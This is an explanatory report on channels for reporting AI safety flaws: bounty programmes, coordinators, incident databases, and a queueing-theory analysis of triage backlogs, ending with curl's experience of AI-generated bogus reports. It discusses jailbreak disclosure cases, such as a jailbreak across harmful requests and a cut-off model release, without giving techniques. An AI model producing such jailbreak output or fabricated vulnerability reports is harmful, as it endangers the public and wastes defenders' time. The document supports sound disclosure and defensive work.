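# Capacity and saturation of channels for reporting AI safety flaws

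## What the reporting channels are and what happens to a report

Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) systems test them before release, but some faults are found only when outsiders use them. For example, a user might get harmful mental-health advice from a chatbot, or a security researcher might find a way to extract someone else's data from it. Developers, government agencies and independent organisations receive reports of such faults through channels such as web forms, inboxes, hotlines and bug bounties (programmes that pay outsiders for valid reports). A limited number of people read the reports, check them and send them to whoever can act on them, which security staff call triage. When reports arrive at least as fast as these people can assess them, the channel is saturated, and either the backlog grows or some reports go unread.

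Software companies have run reporting channels for decades. AI developers started recently, and few publish how many reports they get, so much of the evidence on how channels become overloaded comes from software security. Only some of that evidence applies to AI.

### What counts as reportable

*FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), which surveys existing channels and presents a new reporting form, gives the most careful definitions of flaw, incident, hazard and vulnerability. It defines a flaw as a set of conditions or behaviours that allows someone to violate an explicit or implicit policy on the safety, security or other undesirable effects of an AI system. This is the broadest term, because it requires neither actual harm nor intent to cause it. An incident is an event that has resulted in harm, loss or a policy violation. Hazard and vulnerability both mean a set of conditions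 that may lead to an incident, but safety engineers use "hazard" and security professionals use "vulnerability", usually for a software weakness that an attacker could exploit.

A jailbreak, which is a prompt that gets past a model's safeguards, is a flaw as soon as it works and part of an incident once someone does damage with it. The distinction between flaws and incidents is blurry, because a policy violation alone can turn an event into an incident. Staff at coordination bodies told Longpre and colleagues that the phrase "real-world incident" confused people, and the form now has a plainer question about whether harm has already occurred. The labels matter because operators accept reports by category. OpenAI's form on the bounty platform Bugcrowd is for vulnerabilities only, while the AI Incident Database accepts hazards, vulnerabilities and incidents.

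### The kinds of channel

Only a developer's own staff can change its model, so the developer's channel is the one that matters for getting a flaw fixed. Anthropic and OpenAI run bounty programmes through HackerOne and Bugcrowd, which host them for many clients, and Google runs its own. OpenAI also has a content-report form for ordinary users. Many smaller firms have no reporting channel. According to *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features* (2025), a study of 264 AI vendors, 64% maintain a disclosure channel and 18% explicitly recognise AI vulnerabilities in their policies.

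Security coordinators act as intermediaries between the finder of a flaw and the vendors. The best known is the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC) at Carnegie Mellon University, which has taken vulnerability reports since 1988. Its staff contact every affected vendor, negotiate a period of confidentiality while the vendors prepare a fix, and then publish an advisory. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) has a form for reporting security incidents, chiefly those in government and critical infrastructure. MITRE, an American organisation, maintains a collection of attacks on AI systems called ATLAS. Mozilla's 0DIN pays bounties for AI flaws in any company's products, and its staff also deal with the vendors.

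Incident databases keep a public record. The AI Incident Database (AIID) collects cases reported in the news; the AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) and the AIAAIC repository take submissions about any system. Their editors can classify and publish a case but cannot fix the flaw, and Longpre and colleagues found no process at any of the three for passing reports to affected vendors. Government intake points and hotlines form the last group. Some exist because laws such as the EU AI Act, in Article 73, require companies to report serious incidents. Others handle material that nobody may lawfully send to a developer, such as child sexual abuse imagery, which goes to bodies like the National Center for Missing and Exploited Children in the United States.

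### One report, from submission to disclosure

Suppose a researcher finds a jailbreak that makes a chat model give step-by-step help with breaking into computer networks, and the same wording works on a second company's model.

The researcher has to submit the report herself, and finding the right address may take longer than writing it. Most developers' general bounties exclude jailbreaks. Anthropic's bounty rules of May 2026 direct them to a separate email address, and OpenAI (2026) accepts some of them in private campaigns that researchers must apply to join. A report can therefore be delayed before anyone at the developer knows it exists, while the researcher looks for the right address or decides whether to sign a non-disclosure agreement (NDA). To notify a second company, she has to repeat the process. Zhu, Ghosh and Longpre (2026), in *AI Needs a Better Way to Report Flaws, So We Built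 One*, estimate that notifying a dozen organisations could take a day or more of filling in forms.

An automatic system or a member of the intake staff then acknowledges the report. Anthropic promises an acknowledgement within three business days, and OpenAI (2025) aims for the same in its policy on technical vulnerabilities. An acknowledgement shows only that the report arrived, so the sender can't tell whether it is waiting in a queue or has been discarded. Rich Barton-Cooper, a research manager at the AI safety training programme MATS, emailed the safety address of SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) in October 2025 with evidence of a jailbreak that worked across many harmful requests, including redacted instructions for a chemical weapon. *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) reports that he received only an automated response. This is his own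 account of a single email, and it doesn't establish whether anyone read it.

A first-line reviewer then checks whether the report is in scope. Bugcrowd provides triage for its clients, so the reviewer may work for the platform rather than the developer. OpenAI's safety and security teams reroute misdirected submissions between their two programmes. The researcher does not have to file again, but the report joins another team's queue.

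The next step is to check for duplicates, usually by searching earlier reports for the same flaw. This check is contentious because payment can depend on it. Anthropic pays only for the first reproducible report of a problem and awards one bounty for several vulnerabilities with a single underlying cause. Duplicate jailbreaks are hard to identify because a finder can reword a prompt endlessly. Security researchers warned Longpre and colleagues that reports with small variations in prompts or outputs could flood a system, and suggested using software to compare meaning instead of exact text.

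An engineer or safety specialist has to reproduce the jailbreak. To do this, the developer's staff want to know the model, its version, how the reporter accessed it and the reporter's location. Claude, for example, comes in several model families, versions and modes, and people use it through a website, a programming interface or other companies' products. Most forms have a field for the model's name and little more. When details are missing, the reviewer writes back and the report is on hold until the researcher answers. If the researcher can't supply enough detail, the report is ineligible for a reward under Anthropic's rules.

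Someone at the developer also has to rate the flaw's severity, and rating scales differ. OpenAI's 2024 bounty terms started from Bugcrowd's standard taxonomy but let OpenAI change the rating. Anthropic has drafted a 0–4 scale for cyber jailbreaks based on four judgements: how far the output takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack the technique works for, how little effort a working attack takes, and how easily others could find the technique. If the output takes an attacker no further than existing tools, the score is zero. 0DIN's *Jailbreak Evaluation* uses a 0–10 scale on which breadth across vendors and models counts for 40% of the score. A jailbreak that works on every vendor's models but yields only what public hacking tools already offer would thus score zero on Anthropic's scale and at least four on 0DIN's. Our researcher may well get different ratings from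 the two affected companies.

The last step of triage is sending the report to a team that can act on it. Developers consulted by Longpre and colleagues listed security, privacy, user support, safeguards and safety as separate destinations, so a report could reach the wrong team. Barton-Cooper and Gleave say they have needed personal contacts to get the right team to notice their findings. Nobody routinely forwards reports to other developers whose models have the same flaw.

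Engineers are responsible for fixing the flaw, and might retrain a classifier (a separate AI system that screens requests and answers) or change the model itself. There is disagreement about how long this should take. Google has argued that jailbreaks call for long-term work across disciplines, while Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that some methods let defenders block a whole class of jailbreaks from a few examples. Gleave heads FAR.AI, a non-profit that tests models for several developers before release. He and Barton-Cooper write that even there, the developers alone set the timetable for fixes.

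The programme's staff should tell the researcher the outcome and any reward. OpenAI commits to sharing noteworthy progress. Publication is the last step. Anthropic's general bounty lets researchers publish once the company has confirmed in writing. It also lets them report similar vulnerabilities to other firms. The private jailbreak bounties are stricter. Barton-Cooper and Gleave quote terms that forbid participants from disclosing even resolved jailbreaks without consent.

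The only numerical deadline in these published policies is three days to acknowledge a report. Every later step is described as "prompt", "timely" or a matter of best efforts. A developer can meet that deadline with an automatic email while its backlog of reports grows.

Some reports bypass this sequence. Days after Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, US officials heard that researchers at Amazon and several other companies had jailbroken it. According to CNAS's *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access, and the Commerce Department barred all foreign nationals from using the model. Anthropic then cut off all public access. It has since redeployed the model and opened a HackerOne programme where anyone can report cyber jailbreaks in it without signing an NDA.

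### The survey of twelve reporting systems

Longpre and colleagues offer the only broad comparison of these channels so far. For 12 of the most prominently discussed systems, they recorded general features (scope, anonymity, sharing, public disclosure) and individual fields, counting only information explicitly requested on a form. Between June and August 2025, they also consulted 49 experts from 32 organisations. Fourteen were academics and nine worked for AI developers; the rest came from coordinators, databases, bounty platforms, safety groups and policy bodies. Participants saw early prototypes and answered written questions, and the security researchers among them used the prototype to report real flaws they had already found.

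| System | Reports about | Required fields | Total fields | Anonymous reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (HackerOne) | Anthropic systems | 5 | 9–20 | Yes |
| Google AI bounty | Google systems | 8–9 | 10–12 | No |
| OpenAI content report | OpenAI systems | 6–9 | 12–15 | No |
| OpenAI (Bugcrowd) | OpenAI systems | 4 | 7 | No |
| CERT/CC | Any | 13 | 23–29 | Yes |
| CISA | Any | 18–20 | 28–45 | No |
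| MITRE ATLAS | Any | 15 | 53 | No |
| AVID | Any | 6 | 13–19 | No |
| Mozilla 0DIN | Any | 9 | 10 | No |
| AIID | Any | 7 | 19 | Yes |
| AIAAIC | Any | 9 | 10 | No |
| OECD | Any | 7 | 29 | No |

The table gives a range where some fields depend on earlier answers. Totals run from 7 fields on OpenAI's Bugcrowd form to 53 on MITRE's. Three of the 12 systems allow anonymity. Field counts are a rough guide to effort, since one open text box can cover several kinds of information. By the survey's count, OpenAI's 7 fields capture 11 categories of information and AIAAIC's 10 fields capture 9. The OECD entry is a framework that some governments use internally, and it has no public form yet. The Anthropic entry describes a disclosure programme that Anthropic (2026) closed to new reports on 7 May 2026, when it moved submissions to its bounty.

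Longpre and colleagues identify five design problems in their comparison. First, channels are hard to find. Many AI researchers did not know that OpenAI's and Anthropic's existed, and even fewer knew of CERT/CC or CISA. Second, scope is ambiguous, and operators classify harms by incompatible schemes. Third, the forms collect inconsistent information and often omit details needed for triage. For example, only CERT/CC and Google ask whether the reporter has already gone public or is about to, which recipients called critical for setting priorities. Fourth, recipients seldom pass reports on, so whoever finds a flaw must notify each affected company themselves. Fifth, there is little guidance for cases in which holding the evidence may itself be a crime, as with child sexual abuse material.

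The third problem stems from a disagreement over how much a form should ask. Reporters wanted short forms, and security researchers expected long ones to put people off. Recipients wanted session identifiers so that they could retrieve logs, the reporter's country for legal compliance, and structured categories that software could sort. Both positions are reasonable, because a shorter form saves the reporter work but leaves more for the reviewer. A reporter has to fill in twenty fields only once. If she leaves them blank, a reviewer has to reconstruct the answers or write back and ask, and must do this for every incomplete report. But a reporter who gives up on a long form may leave a serious flaw unreported.

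FLARE-AI, a form built by Longpre and colleagues, has six required fields and up to thirty in all, with early answers determining which later questions appear. It turns one submission into a machine-readable report that the reporter can send to many developers, coordinators and databases. At the July 2026 launch, Zhu and colleagues described it as a demo that delivered reports to only a few participating organisations. It is not yet known whether the design works, and its effect on reporting rates and triage efficiency is left to future research. The form saves reporters from filling in a separate form for each recipient, but it may strain developers' capacity by sending the same report to a dozen of them, each of whose staff will still have to reproduce the flaw on their own model.

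### The 2025 proposal for coordinated disclosure

FLARE-AI grew out of an earlier position paper by many of the same people, with 34 authors from machine learning, law, security and policy. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman et al., 2025) asked researchers to file standardised flaw reports and follow agreed rules of engagement. It asked developers to open disclosure programmes with a broad scope and a legal safe harbour, meaning a promise not to sue people who test in good faith. It also called for shared infrastructure to distribute reports to everyone affected.

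In *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, Longpre and Appel propose a standard report containing the system, timestamps, a description of the flaw, steps to reproduce it, the policy it violates and tags for setting priorities. For flaws in a model's output, they recommend including statistics on how often the bad output appears for relevant prompts, which would shift some of the reproduction work to the finder. An AI Disclosure Coordination Center would then route each report to developers, hosting services, app makers and government agencies, and set the delay before publication. They argue that the center is needed because AI flaws often transfer from one company's system to another's. In Stanford HAI's *A Framework to Report AI's Flaws* (2025), Longpre said that finders at the time either emailed a developer and heard nothing back or shamed it on social media.

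Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose a similar clearinghouse for jailbreaks, modelled on CERT/CC. Its staff would also grade severity against a common rubric. A central body could save developers work by checking for duplicates and rating severity once for all of them. But reports would have to go through its queue before reaching the developers' own, and its value would depend on how many qualified people it employed.

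### What developers publish about volume and speed

The FLARE-AI survey compares forms and policies. It does not include report counts or response times, so it cannot show which of the twelve channels is keeping up with its reports. As of late 2026, no developer appears to publish how many flaw reports it receives, how many are waiting, or how long it takes to reach a verdict.

Bounty platforms show only part of what happens to reports. In April 2023, when OpenAI's bounty was new and its queue was short, its Bugcrowd page listed 14 vulnerabilities and showed that staff accepted or rejected a submission within two hours on average (Fortune, 2023). In spring 2026, Quinn, in *OpenAI Launches AI Safety Bug Bounty*, reported 417 rewarded findings in the security programme and two in the safety programme, which had opened days earlier. Over three years, 417 comes to about a dozen a month, but this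 counts only the reports that survived triage. If half of all submissions earned a reward, staff would have judged about two dozen a month. If one in twenty did, they would have judged well over two hundred. The page does not show which estimate is closer.

The most detailed public numbers from an AI developer cover the flaws it reports to others. Anthropic (2026) maintains a dashboard, current to 2 November, of vulnerabilities that its Claude models find in other people's open-source software. Outside security firms help check these vulnerabilities before the maintainers hear of them. The dashboard does not cover reports that Anthropic receives.

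## How a queue of reports grows: arrivals, capacity and waiting time

The number of reports a channel receives, the number waiting and the time to a verdict are linked, so anyone who knew two of these unpublished figures could calculate the third. The link comes from queueing theory, a branch of mathematics that engineers began developing in the early twentieth century to plan telephone networks. The same link holds for any queue that meets the theory's assumptions, including queues of phone calls, software bugs or jailbreaks.

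### Little's law

The basic relation is L = λW, where L is the average number of reports in the system, including any under review, λ (lambda) is the arrival rate, and W is the average time from a report's arrival to its verdict. If a channel receives 8 reports a day and holds 120 on average, the average time to a verdict is 15 days.

*Little's Law* (Little and Graves, 2008) gives the example of a student who receives 50 emails a day that need an answer and has an average of 150 unanswered emails in her inbox. She can divide 150 by 50 to find that she takes an average of three days to answer an email, without timing any of them.

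A graph of the number of reports in the system over a long period shows why the relation holds. The area under the curve is the total number of days that all the reports spent in the system. Dividing this area by the length of the period gives L, and dividing it by the number of reports gives W. L therefore equals W multiplied by the number of reports per day, λ.

*A Proof for the Queuing Formula* (Little, 1961) proves the relation without assuming anything about the number of reviewers, the order in which they work or how long each job takes. The "system" can be the whole channel, only the unopened reports or only the urgent ones, as long as all three quantities refer to the same thing. They are easy to mismatch when some arrivals never join the queue. Suppose an automatic filter discards half of the 8 daily reports on arrival, and the other half make up the 120 in the system. The average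 over all reports is still 15 days, but that includes the discarded ones, which waited no time. The reports that a person reads take 30 days on average. Little points out that the law holds for either count, as long as λ and W cover the same reports.

The law also requires a steady state, in which the backlog fluctuates around a stable average. It doesn't predict the delay at a given level of staffing, because it doesn't include triage capacity.

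### Utilisation and delay

Triage capacity, written μ (mu), is the number of reports a team can judge per day. Utilisation is the arrival rate divided by capacity, ρ = λ/μ. If ρ is below 1, it is also the share of time the team is busy. Over a long period, a team that keeps up must judge as many reports as arrive. It judges μ a day while busy and none while idle, so it must be busy for a fraction λ/μ of the time (Zukerman, 2013, *Introduction to Queueing Theory and Stochastic Teletraffic Models*).

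A hypothetical team can judge 10 reports a day and, for now, works on one at a time in order of arrival. Two assumptions make the calculation simple. The first is that reports arrive at random, independently of one another, so the average queue that new reports find is the same as the average queue over time. The second is that judging times follow an exponential distribution, so the time a reviewer has already spent on a report doesn't help predict how much longer it will take.

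A new report then finds L others ahead of it on average, each of which takes 1/μ days. Its own judging takes another 1/μ, so W = (L + 1)/μ. Replacing L with λW and solving for W gives:

W = 1/(μ − λ)

| Arrivals a day | Utilisation | Spare capacity (reports a day) | Mean time in system | Mean number present |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 80% | 2 | 0.5 days | 4 |
| 9.5 | 95% | 0.5 | 2 days | 19 |
| 9.9 | 99% | 0.1 | 10 days | 99 |

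In all three rows the team can judge more reports than it receives, yet the delay in the last row is twenty times that in the first. Delay depends on the spare capacity, μ − λ, and a small rise in arrivals can use up most of it. When arrivals rise by 19%, from 8 to 9.5 a day, the spare capacity falls by three quarters and the mean time quadruples. A further 4% rise multiplies the mean time by five.

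This happens because reviewers cannot save up idle time. If the queue is empty by noon on Monday, the team cannot use the free afternoon to review Tuesday's reports, and any excess on Tuesday waits until the team next has spare time. At 8 arrivals a day, the team is idle for a fifth of the time, so it soon clears a backlog. At 9.9, it is idle for 1% of the time, and a backlog from one bad day can last for weeks.

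Some reports also take much longer than the average. In this model, about 37% take longer than the mean and 5% take more than three times the mean. At 9.9 arrivals a day, one report in twenty therefore takes over a month, which matters to a team that has promised answers by a deadline.

### A three-week surge

Suppose that arrivals jump from 8 to 32 a day for three weeks, perhaps after the release of a new model, and then return to 8. The team works seven days a week and still judges 10 reports a day. The backlog grows by 22 reports a day for 21 days, a total of 462. Once arrivals return to normal, the team can judge only 2 more reports a day than it receives, so clearing the backlog takes 231 days, or more than seven months.

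This calculation treats reports as a steady flow, which queueing theorists call a fluid approximation. *A Survey of Parameter and State Estimation in Queues* (2020) uses one for a queue that starts with a backlog. The approximation ignores day-to-day randomness, which matters little when the backlog is this large. In the random model from the previous example, the mean time to clear 462 reports is also 231 days, with a standard deviation of about 32 days.

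A report that arrives on the last day of the surge has about 460 others ahead of it and waits 46 days. Most of the delayed reports arrive after the surge, when another 1,848 come in at the normal rate over 231 days and join the same queue. Little's law gives the average delay even though the channel is far from a steady state, because Little and Graves show that the law is exact for any period that begins and ends with an empty system. Over the whole 252 days, 2,520 reports arrive, or 10 a day, and the average backlog is 231. Dividing the backlog by the arrival rate gives an average time in the system of about 23 days, compared with half a day before the surge.

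Recovery time is very sensitive to the normal load. If arrivals settle at 9 a day instead of 8, clearing the backlog takes 462 days. At 9.5 it takes 924, and at 10 the team never catches up. If arrivals settle at 8 and extra staff raise capacity from 10 to 12 a day, spare capacity doubles and recovery time halves to about 116 days.

### Why unevenness lengthens waits

If reports arrived at exact intervals of a ninth of a day and each took exactly a tenth of a day to judge, no report would wait. Greaves (2012) points out in *Kingman Generalised G/G/1 Queuing* that delay in a perfectly regular queue stays flat until the load reaches capacity. In the usual curve, delay climbs steeply before that point because the gaps between reports and the time needed to judge them vary.

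A report's wait equals the previous report's wait, plus the time taken to judge that previous report, minus the gap between their arrivals. If the result is negative, the wait is zero. A short gap or a slow judgement adds to the wait in full, but a long gap can only reduce it to zero, so these effects don't cancel out.

The British mathematician John Kingman used this relation to estimate the average wait when a team is close to capacity. In its common form, his approximation is:

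mean wait before judging ≈ τ × ρ/(1 − ρ) × (cₐ² + cₛ²)/2

Here τ (tau) is the mean time to judge a report. The coefficients of variation, cₐ for the gaps between arrivals and cₛ for the judging times, are each the standard deviation divided by the mean. Both equal 1 in the simple random model. At 9.5 arrivals a day, the formula gives a wait of 1.9 days. Judging takes another 0.1 days, which gives the total of 2 days in the table.

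The mean wait also grows if the average judging time stays at 48 minutes, a tenth of an eight-hour day, but individual times vary more. If nineteen reports in twenty take about 25 minutes, because they are duplicates or clearly out of scope, and the twentieth takes a full day to reproduce, the squared coefficient of variation for judging times rises from 1 to about 4.3. The mean wait then rises from 1.9 days to 5, even though the team receives and judges as many reports as before and utilisation is still 95%. If every report took exactly 48 minutes, the wait would be just under a day.

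Kingman (1962) proved in *On Queues in Heavy Traffic* that, under fairly general conditions, waiting times in a single-server queue approach an exponential distribution as utilisation approaches 1. This result underlies the single-server approximation and shows that long individual delays are not peculiar to the simple model. Kingman also found an upper bound on the mean wait, which Li and Goldberg (2017), in *Simple and explicit bounds for multi-server queues with $1/(1-\rho)$ scaling*, describe as becoming exact near full load. The formula is less accurate at moderate loads.

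### Several reviewers

Most teams have more than one reviewer, so their total capacity is the number of reviewers times the rate at which each one works. Five people who each judge 2 reports a day have the same capacity as the single fast reviewer assumed so far, but the delays differ by an amount that depends on whether the five share one queue or each have their own. The table gives the mean time from arrival to verdict, in days, with random arrivals and judging times and with reports assigned at random to the separate queues.

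| Arrivals a day | One reviewer judging 10 a day | Five reviewers, shared queue | Five reviewers, separate queues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 2.5 |
| 9.5 | 2 | 2.3 | 10 |
| 9.9 | 10 | 10.3 | 50 |

With a shared queue, the five do slightly worse than one fast reviewer, because each report takes half a day to judge once a reviewer opens it. The difference hardly matters close to capacity. Li and Goldberg recount earlier work proving that, for a fixed number of servers, waits near full load approach those of a single server with the same combined speed. A shared queue also limits the delay caused by a report that takes a whole day, because that report occupies only one reviewer while the other four keep working.

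Separate queues are much worse, because one reviewer may be idle while another has a backlog. Assigning reports to reviewers in strict rotation helps a little. Developers that send reports to separate security, privacy and safety teams are closer to the last column than the middle one. Specialising makes sense because few people can judge every kind of flaw, but these developers lose some of the benefit of a larger staff.

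Kingman's approximation is less dependable for teams than for one reviewer. According to Li and Goldberg, mathematicians had looked for a general version of his upper limit for more than fifty years, and at least one popular textbook wrongly claimed to have it. Li and Goldberg proved the first simple general version. They also cite earlier work showing that two queues with the same averages and variances can have very different mean waits.

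### Priority rules

Triage teams seldom work strictly in order of arrival. Cobham (1954), in *Priority Assignment in Waiting Line Problems*, worked out the average wait when urgent jobs go ahead of routine ones, with messages on a crowded communication line as his example. In the usual version, a reviewer finishes the report in hand before turning to an urgent one. As Virtamo, in *Priority queues*, sets out the result, the mean waits are:

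urgent: R/(1 − ρ₁)

routine: R/((1 − ρ₁)(1 − ρ₁ − ρ₂))

R is the average time a new arrival waits for the reviewer to finish the current report. Urgent reports take up a share ρ₁ of the reviewer's time, and routine reports take up a share ρ₂. The denominator of the formula for urgent reports does not include ρ₂, because routine reports delay urgent ones only through R.

In the earlier example of a single reviewer with 9.5 arrivals a day, reports wait 1.9 days on average. If 2 of the 9.5 are urgent and the reviewer takes those first, their mean wait falls to just under an hour of working time, while that of the other 7.5 rises to 2.4 days. The average over all reports is still 1.9 days, provided both kinds take equally long to judge.

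The benefit shrinks as more reports are marked urgent. If 8 of the 9.5 reports are marked urgent, the urgent reports wait about half a day and the remaining 1.5 wait 9.5 days. Reporters have a motive to call their own findings urgent, so someone has to check the label, which also takes time.

Handling the shortest reports first can reduce the average wait. *Machine Repair as a Priority Waiting-Line Problem* applied Cobham's results to this rule. In the earlier mixture of nineteen quick reports for each one that needs a day, putting the quick ones first cuts their mean wait from 5 days to half a day, and the average over all reports falls to about 0.9 days. However, the reports that need a day now wait an average of 9.5 days. This is a bad tradeoff if those reports are also the serious ones, and a published average would make it look like an improvement.

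A better rule considers both the cost of waiting and the length of the job. *Optimal Priority Assignment with Heterogeneous Waiting Costs* derived the best way to sort jobs into priority classes by either measure or by both. With two classes and a heavy load, it can be best to give priority to nearly all jobs and leave only a few to wait. A triage team could follow this rule only if it could estimate cost and length quickly, which is hard for a flaw that nobody has reproduced yet.

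No ordering rule helps a channel that is permanently saturated. Cobham claimed in his original paper that his formula still held for such a channel, but withdrew the claim in *Letter to the Editor---Priority Assignment* (1955). During the surge to 32 reports a day, a team of this size could still answer the 8 urgent reports within about half a day each. It would then have time for only 2 of the 24 routine ones, and the whole backlog would be routine reports.

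### Reporters who leave and reporters who write again

The models so far assume that no one leaves the queue before being served. *Asymptotic Behavior of General Queues with One Server* (1961), for instance, explicitly rules out early departures. But people who report flaws can lose interest, stop answering questions or publish the finding themselves.

Suppose that reporters in the surge example give up after 30 days on average and that the team closes their reports when they do. The backlog then peaks at about 330 instead of 462 and clears in 56 days instead of 231. But the team never judges about 350 of the reports, and the flaws they describe may still exist. An average delay calculated only from judged reports would leave these cases out.

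A report can stay in the inbox after its sender has given up, whereas a customer who walks out of a shop shortens the line. The report then becomes harder to judge, because the sender no longer answers questions such as which version of the model was involved. It also becomes more urgent if the sender has published the flaw. A sender who gives up therefore relieves the reporting channel only if the team discards the report, which may be the wrong decision.

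Reporters who write again add to the backlog, because handling their follow-ups takes time away from judging reports. Suppose that each waiting reporter sends a follow-up every ten days, and that handling one takes a tenth of the time needed to judge a report. Every 100 reports in the backlog then reduce the team's capacity by one report a day. This loss is negligible with 4 reports waiting, but with 200 it equals the team's entire spare capacity of 2 a day. Beyond that, the backlog grows even at the normal arrival rate.

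Under these assumptions, the backlog passes 200 after about nine days. By the end of the third week it is about 510 rather than 462, and follow-ups take half the team's time. Arrivals then return to 8 a day, but the team can now judge only about 5, so the backlog keeps growing. To stop the growth, the team has to add staff or stop answering follow-ups. The second option saves reviewers' time but gives reporters another reason to give up or publish.

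Which effect is stronger depends on how patient reporters are and how often they write. The rates used here are invented, but a tipping point exists whatever the exact figures, as long as follow-ups take up reviewers' time and reporters keep sending them. If impatient reporters leave quickly enough, the backlog levels off before reaching the tipping point.

### Where real channels differ from the models

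Reports of AI flaws are unlikely to arrive independently. One person who finds a working technique may send in five variants on the same afternoon. If reports always came in groups of five, the mean time in the single-reviewer model would triple, from 2 days to 6 at an average of 9.5 arrivals a day. Longer bursts cause longer delays. Suppose arrivals alternate between a week at 15 a day and a week at 1 a day, so the average is still 8. The fluid approximation gives an average delay of 1.7 days from the alternation alone, compared with half a day for random arrivals. If busy and quiet periods last four weeks each, the delay is nearly 7 days. A channel can therefore average 80% utilisation over a year and still be saturated for months of it.

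A queue also takes time to reach its long-run averages. A team that started with an empty inbox and received 9.9 reports a day would need several years of unchanged conditions before its average delay settled at 10 days. No AI company's products or users stay the same for that long. Close to capacity, the formulas are therefore more useful for showing how sensitive a channel is than for predicting next month's delay.

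Reviewers don't work at a constant pace either. Little and Graves assume in their email example that the rate of work stays steady whatever the size of the backlog. A team facing 462 unread reports may work faster, or may tire and lose people. Spare capacity is the small difference between the review rate and the arrival rate, so modest changes in pace greatly change how long the backlog takes to clear. At 11 reports a day it clears in 154 days, and at 9 it takes 462. Reviewers who speed up by checking less thoroughly may also reject valid reports, and some of those will come back as appeals.

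Reports do not all take equally long to judge, and allowing for this is perhaps the most important correction for AI channels. Telephone engineers do so by measuring load in erlangs, which are the arrival rate multiplied by the mean time each job takes, and Zukerman adds up the loads from different users in this way. One erlang is enough work to keep one server busy all the time. If all 32 daily reports in the surge take a tenth of a day, the load on the single reviewer is 3.2 erlangs. If the extra 24 are instead duplicates that take a fifth as long, the load is 1.28 erlangs, and the team recovers in about 29 days instead of 231.

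The time saved on a duplicate report depends on how quickly a reviewer can recognise it. Two reports of the same software crash may contain matching error logs, which make the duplicate easy to spot. If a report describes a reworded jailbreak, the reviewer may have to reproduce both versions to see that they are related, and so save no time.

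## Why the number of reports rises

The arrival rate, which the queue calculations took as given, depends on how many people look for flaws, how much work a report takes and what they expect in return. The best public record of how these factors change comes from curl, an open-source program for transferring data, whose lead developer, Daniel Stenberg, has been publishing report counts since 2020. Stenberg writes that every one of the hundreds of reports the project received over a few months of 2026 involved AI to some extent, so the record is relevant to AI channels even though curl isn't an AI system.

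### What a reporter stands to gain

Someone who reports flaws for money will send a report if the reward, multiplied by the chance of getting it, is worth more than the time it takes to find the flaw and write it up. The curl bug bounty paid roughly $500 for a low-severity vulnerability, $2,500 for a medium one and almost $5,000 for a high one (Stenberg, 2024, *curl bug-bounty stats*).

Suppose a skilled researcher spends 40 hours on a search that has an even chance of finding a medium-severity vulnerability. Her expected pay is about $31 an hour. Someone else spends 15 minutes asking a chatbot for a vulnerability and pasting its answer into the form. If one in fifty of his reports describes a real low-severity vulnerability, his expected pay is $10 per report, or $40 an hour. The hours and odds are invented, but the example shows how someone can submit worthless reports 98% of the time and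 still earn more per hour than an expert.

A person can submit fifty reports that yield one minor vulnerability because other people spend the time checking them. *Death by a thousand slops* (Stenberg, 2025) states that each report occupied three or four members of curl's security team, perhaps for half an hour each and sometimes for up to three hours. At half an hour per person, fifty reports would take at least 75 hours of the team's time.

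Penalties could discourage weak reports, but they have little effect on newcomers. HackerOne lowers a reporter's reputation score when a project closes a report as not applicable. Stenberg found that this worried only experienced users, since anyone else could open a new account the following week. Cutting the reward doesn't help much either, because it reduces pay for experts and chatbot users in the same proportion. A fixed cost for each report, such as a deposit, would fall mainly on people who send many reports.

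Better AI tools make it easier to find a flaw and write it up, including for careful reporters. A reproducer, a script that triggers the flaw so that the team can see it happen, used to be a complicated part of a reporter's work. Stenberg says it now takes a prompt or two.

Money is only one motive. Stenberg thought that many of the people who sent curl worthless reports sincerely believed they were helping. Publicity also increases the number of reports, because it makes many people look at the same thing at once. Stenberg writes that whenever curl announces vulnerabilities and their fixes, people feed them to AI models to search for similar mistakes or gaps in the fixes. Publishing results can therefore bring a channel more reports.

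More people could probably report flaws in a chatbot than in curl. To find a flaw in curl, someone has to examine its code or run a tool that does, whereas anyone who uses a chatbot may come across a harmful answer.

### Three kinds of growth

A channel may receive more reports because people are sending more invalid ones, more duplicates of valid ones, or more reports of flaws that nobody had reported before. The same increase has different consequences in each case.

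Invalid reports take up triage time for no benefit, although reviewers can often dismiss the worst of them in a few minutes. Stenberg warned in 2024 that long, well-written reports of non-existent problems did more damage, because the team had to analyse them before rejecting them. A duplicate of a valid report also takes up triage time, and the team learns little from it except that other people can find the flaw too. A report of a new flaw adds repair work. At curl, someone has to write a patch, work out when the flaw entered the code, write an advisory and discuss all this with the reporter.

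### curl's reports up to 2024

Stenberg estimates that curl has about thirty billion installations, in devices including phones, cars, televisions and game consoles. The project launched its bounty on HackerOne in April 2019. In the first year, before chatbots could write plausible reports, it received 112 reports, of which 6 (about 5%) described real security problems (Stenberg, 2020, *curl's bug bounty one year in*).

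By October 2024 the total had reached 477. The team had confirmed 73 as vulnerabilities (15%), treated 92 as ordinary bugs (19%) and rejected 311 (65%). Of the 365 reports received after the first year, 18% were vulnerabilities. The arrival rate had also fallen, from about nine a month in the first year to about seven. One plausible explanation is that the launch attracted people hoping for easy money, who left when they didn't get any.

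Reports showed no sign of surging in 2024. In April 2024 Stenberg, posting as bagder, counted 439 submissions, so only 38 more arrived in the next five and a half months. The team was keeping up, typically sending a first response within an hour and taking 36 hours to establish that a report described a security problem. Stenberg called the bounty an astounding success, and complained mainly about people who ran automatic scanners and forwarded the results without checking them.

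Good reports came from a small group. Only 27 people had shared the 69 payments, and one of them, Harry Sintonen, had received 25. A change that drove away a handful of these researchers could have deprived curl of many of the good reports it was getting through the bounty.

### The flood of 2025

In the first half of 2025, curl received about two reports a week, slightly more than before. Only about 5% turned out to be real vulnerabilities. Stenberg classed about 20% of all submissions as "AI slop", his term for worthless reports evidently generated with AI.

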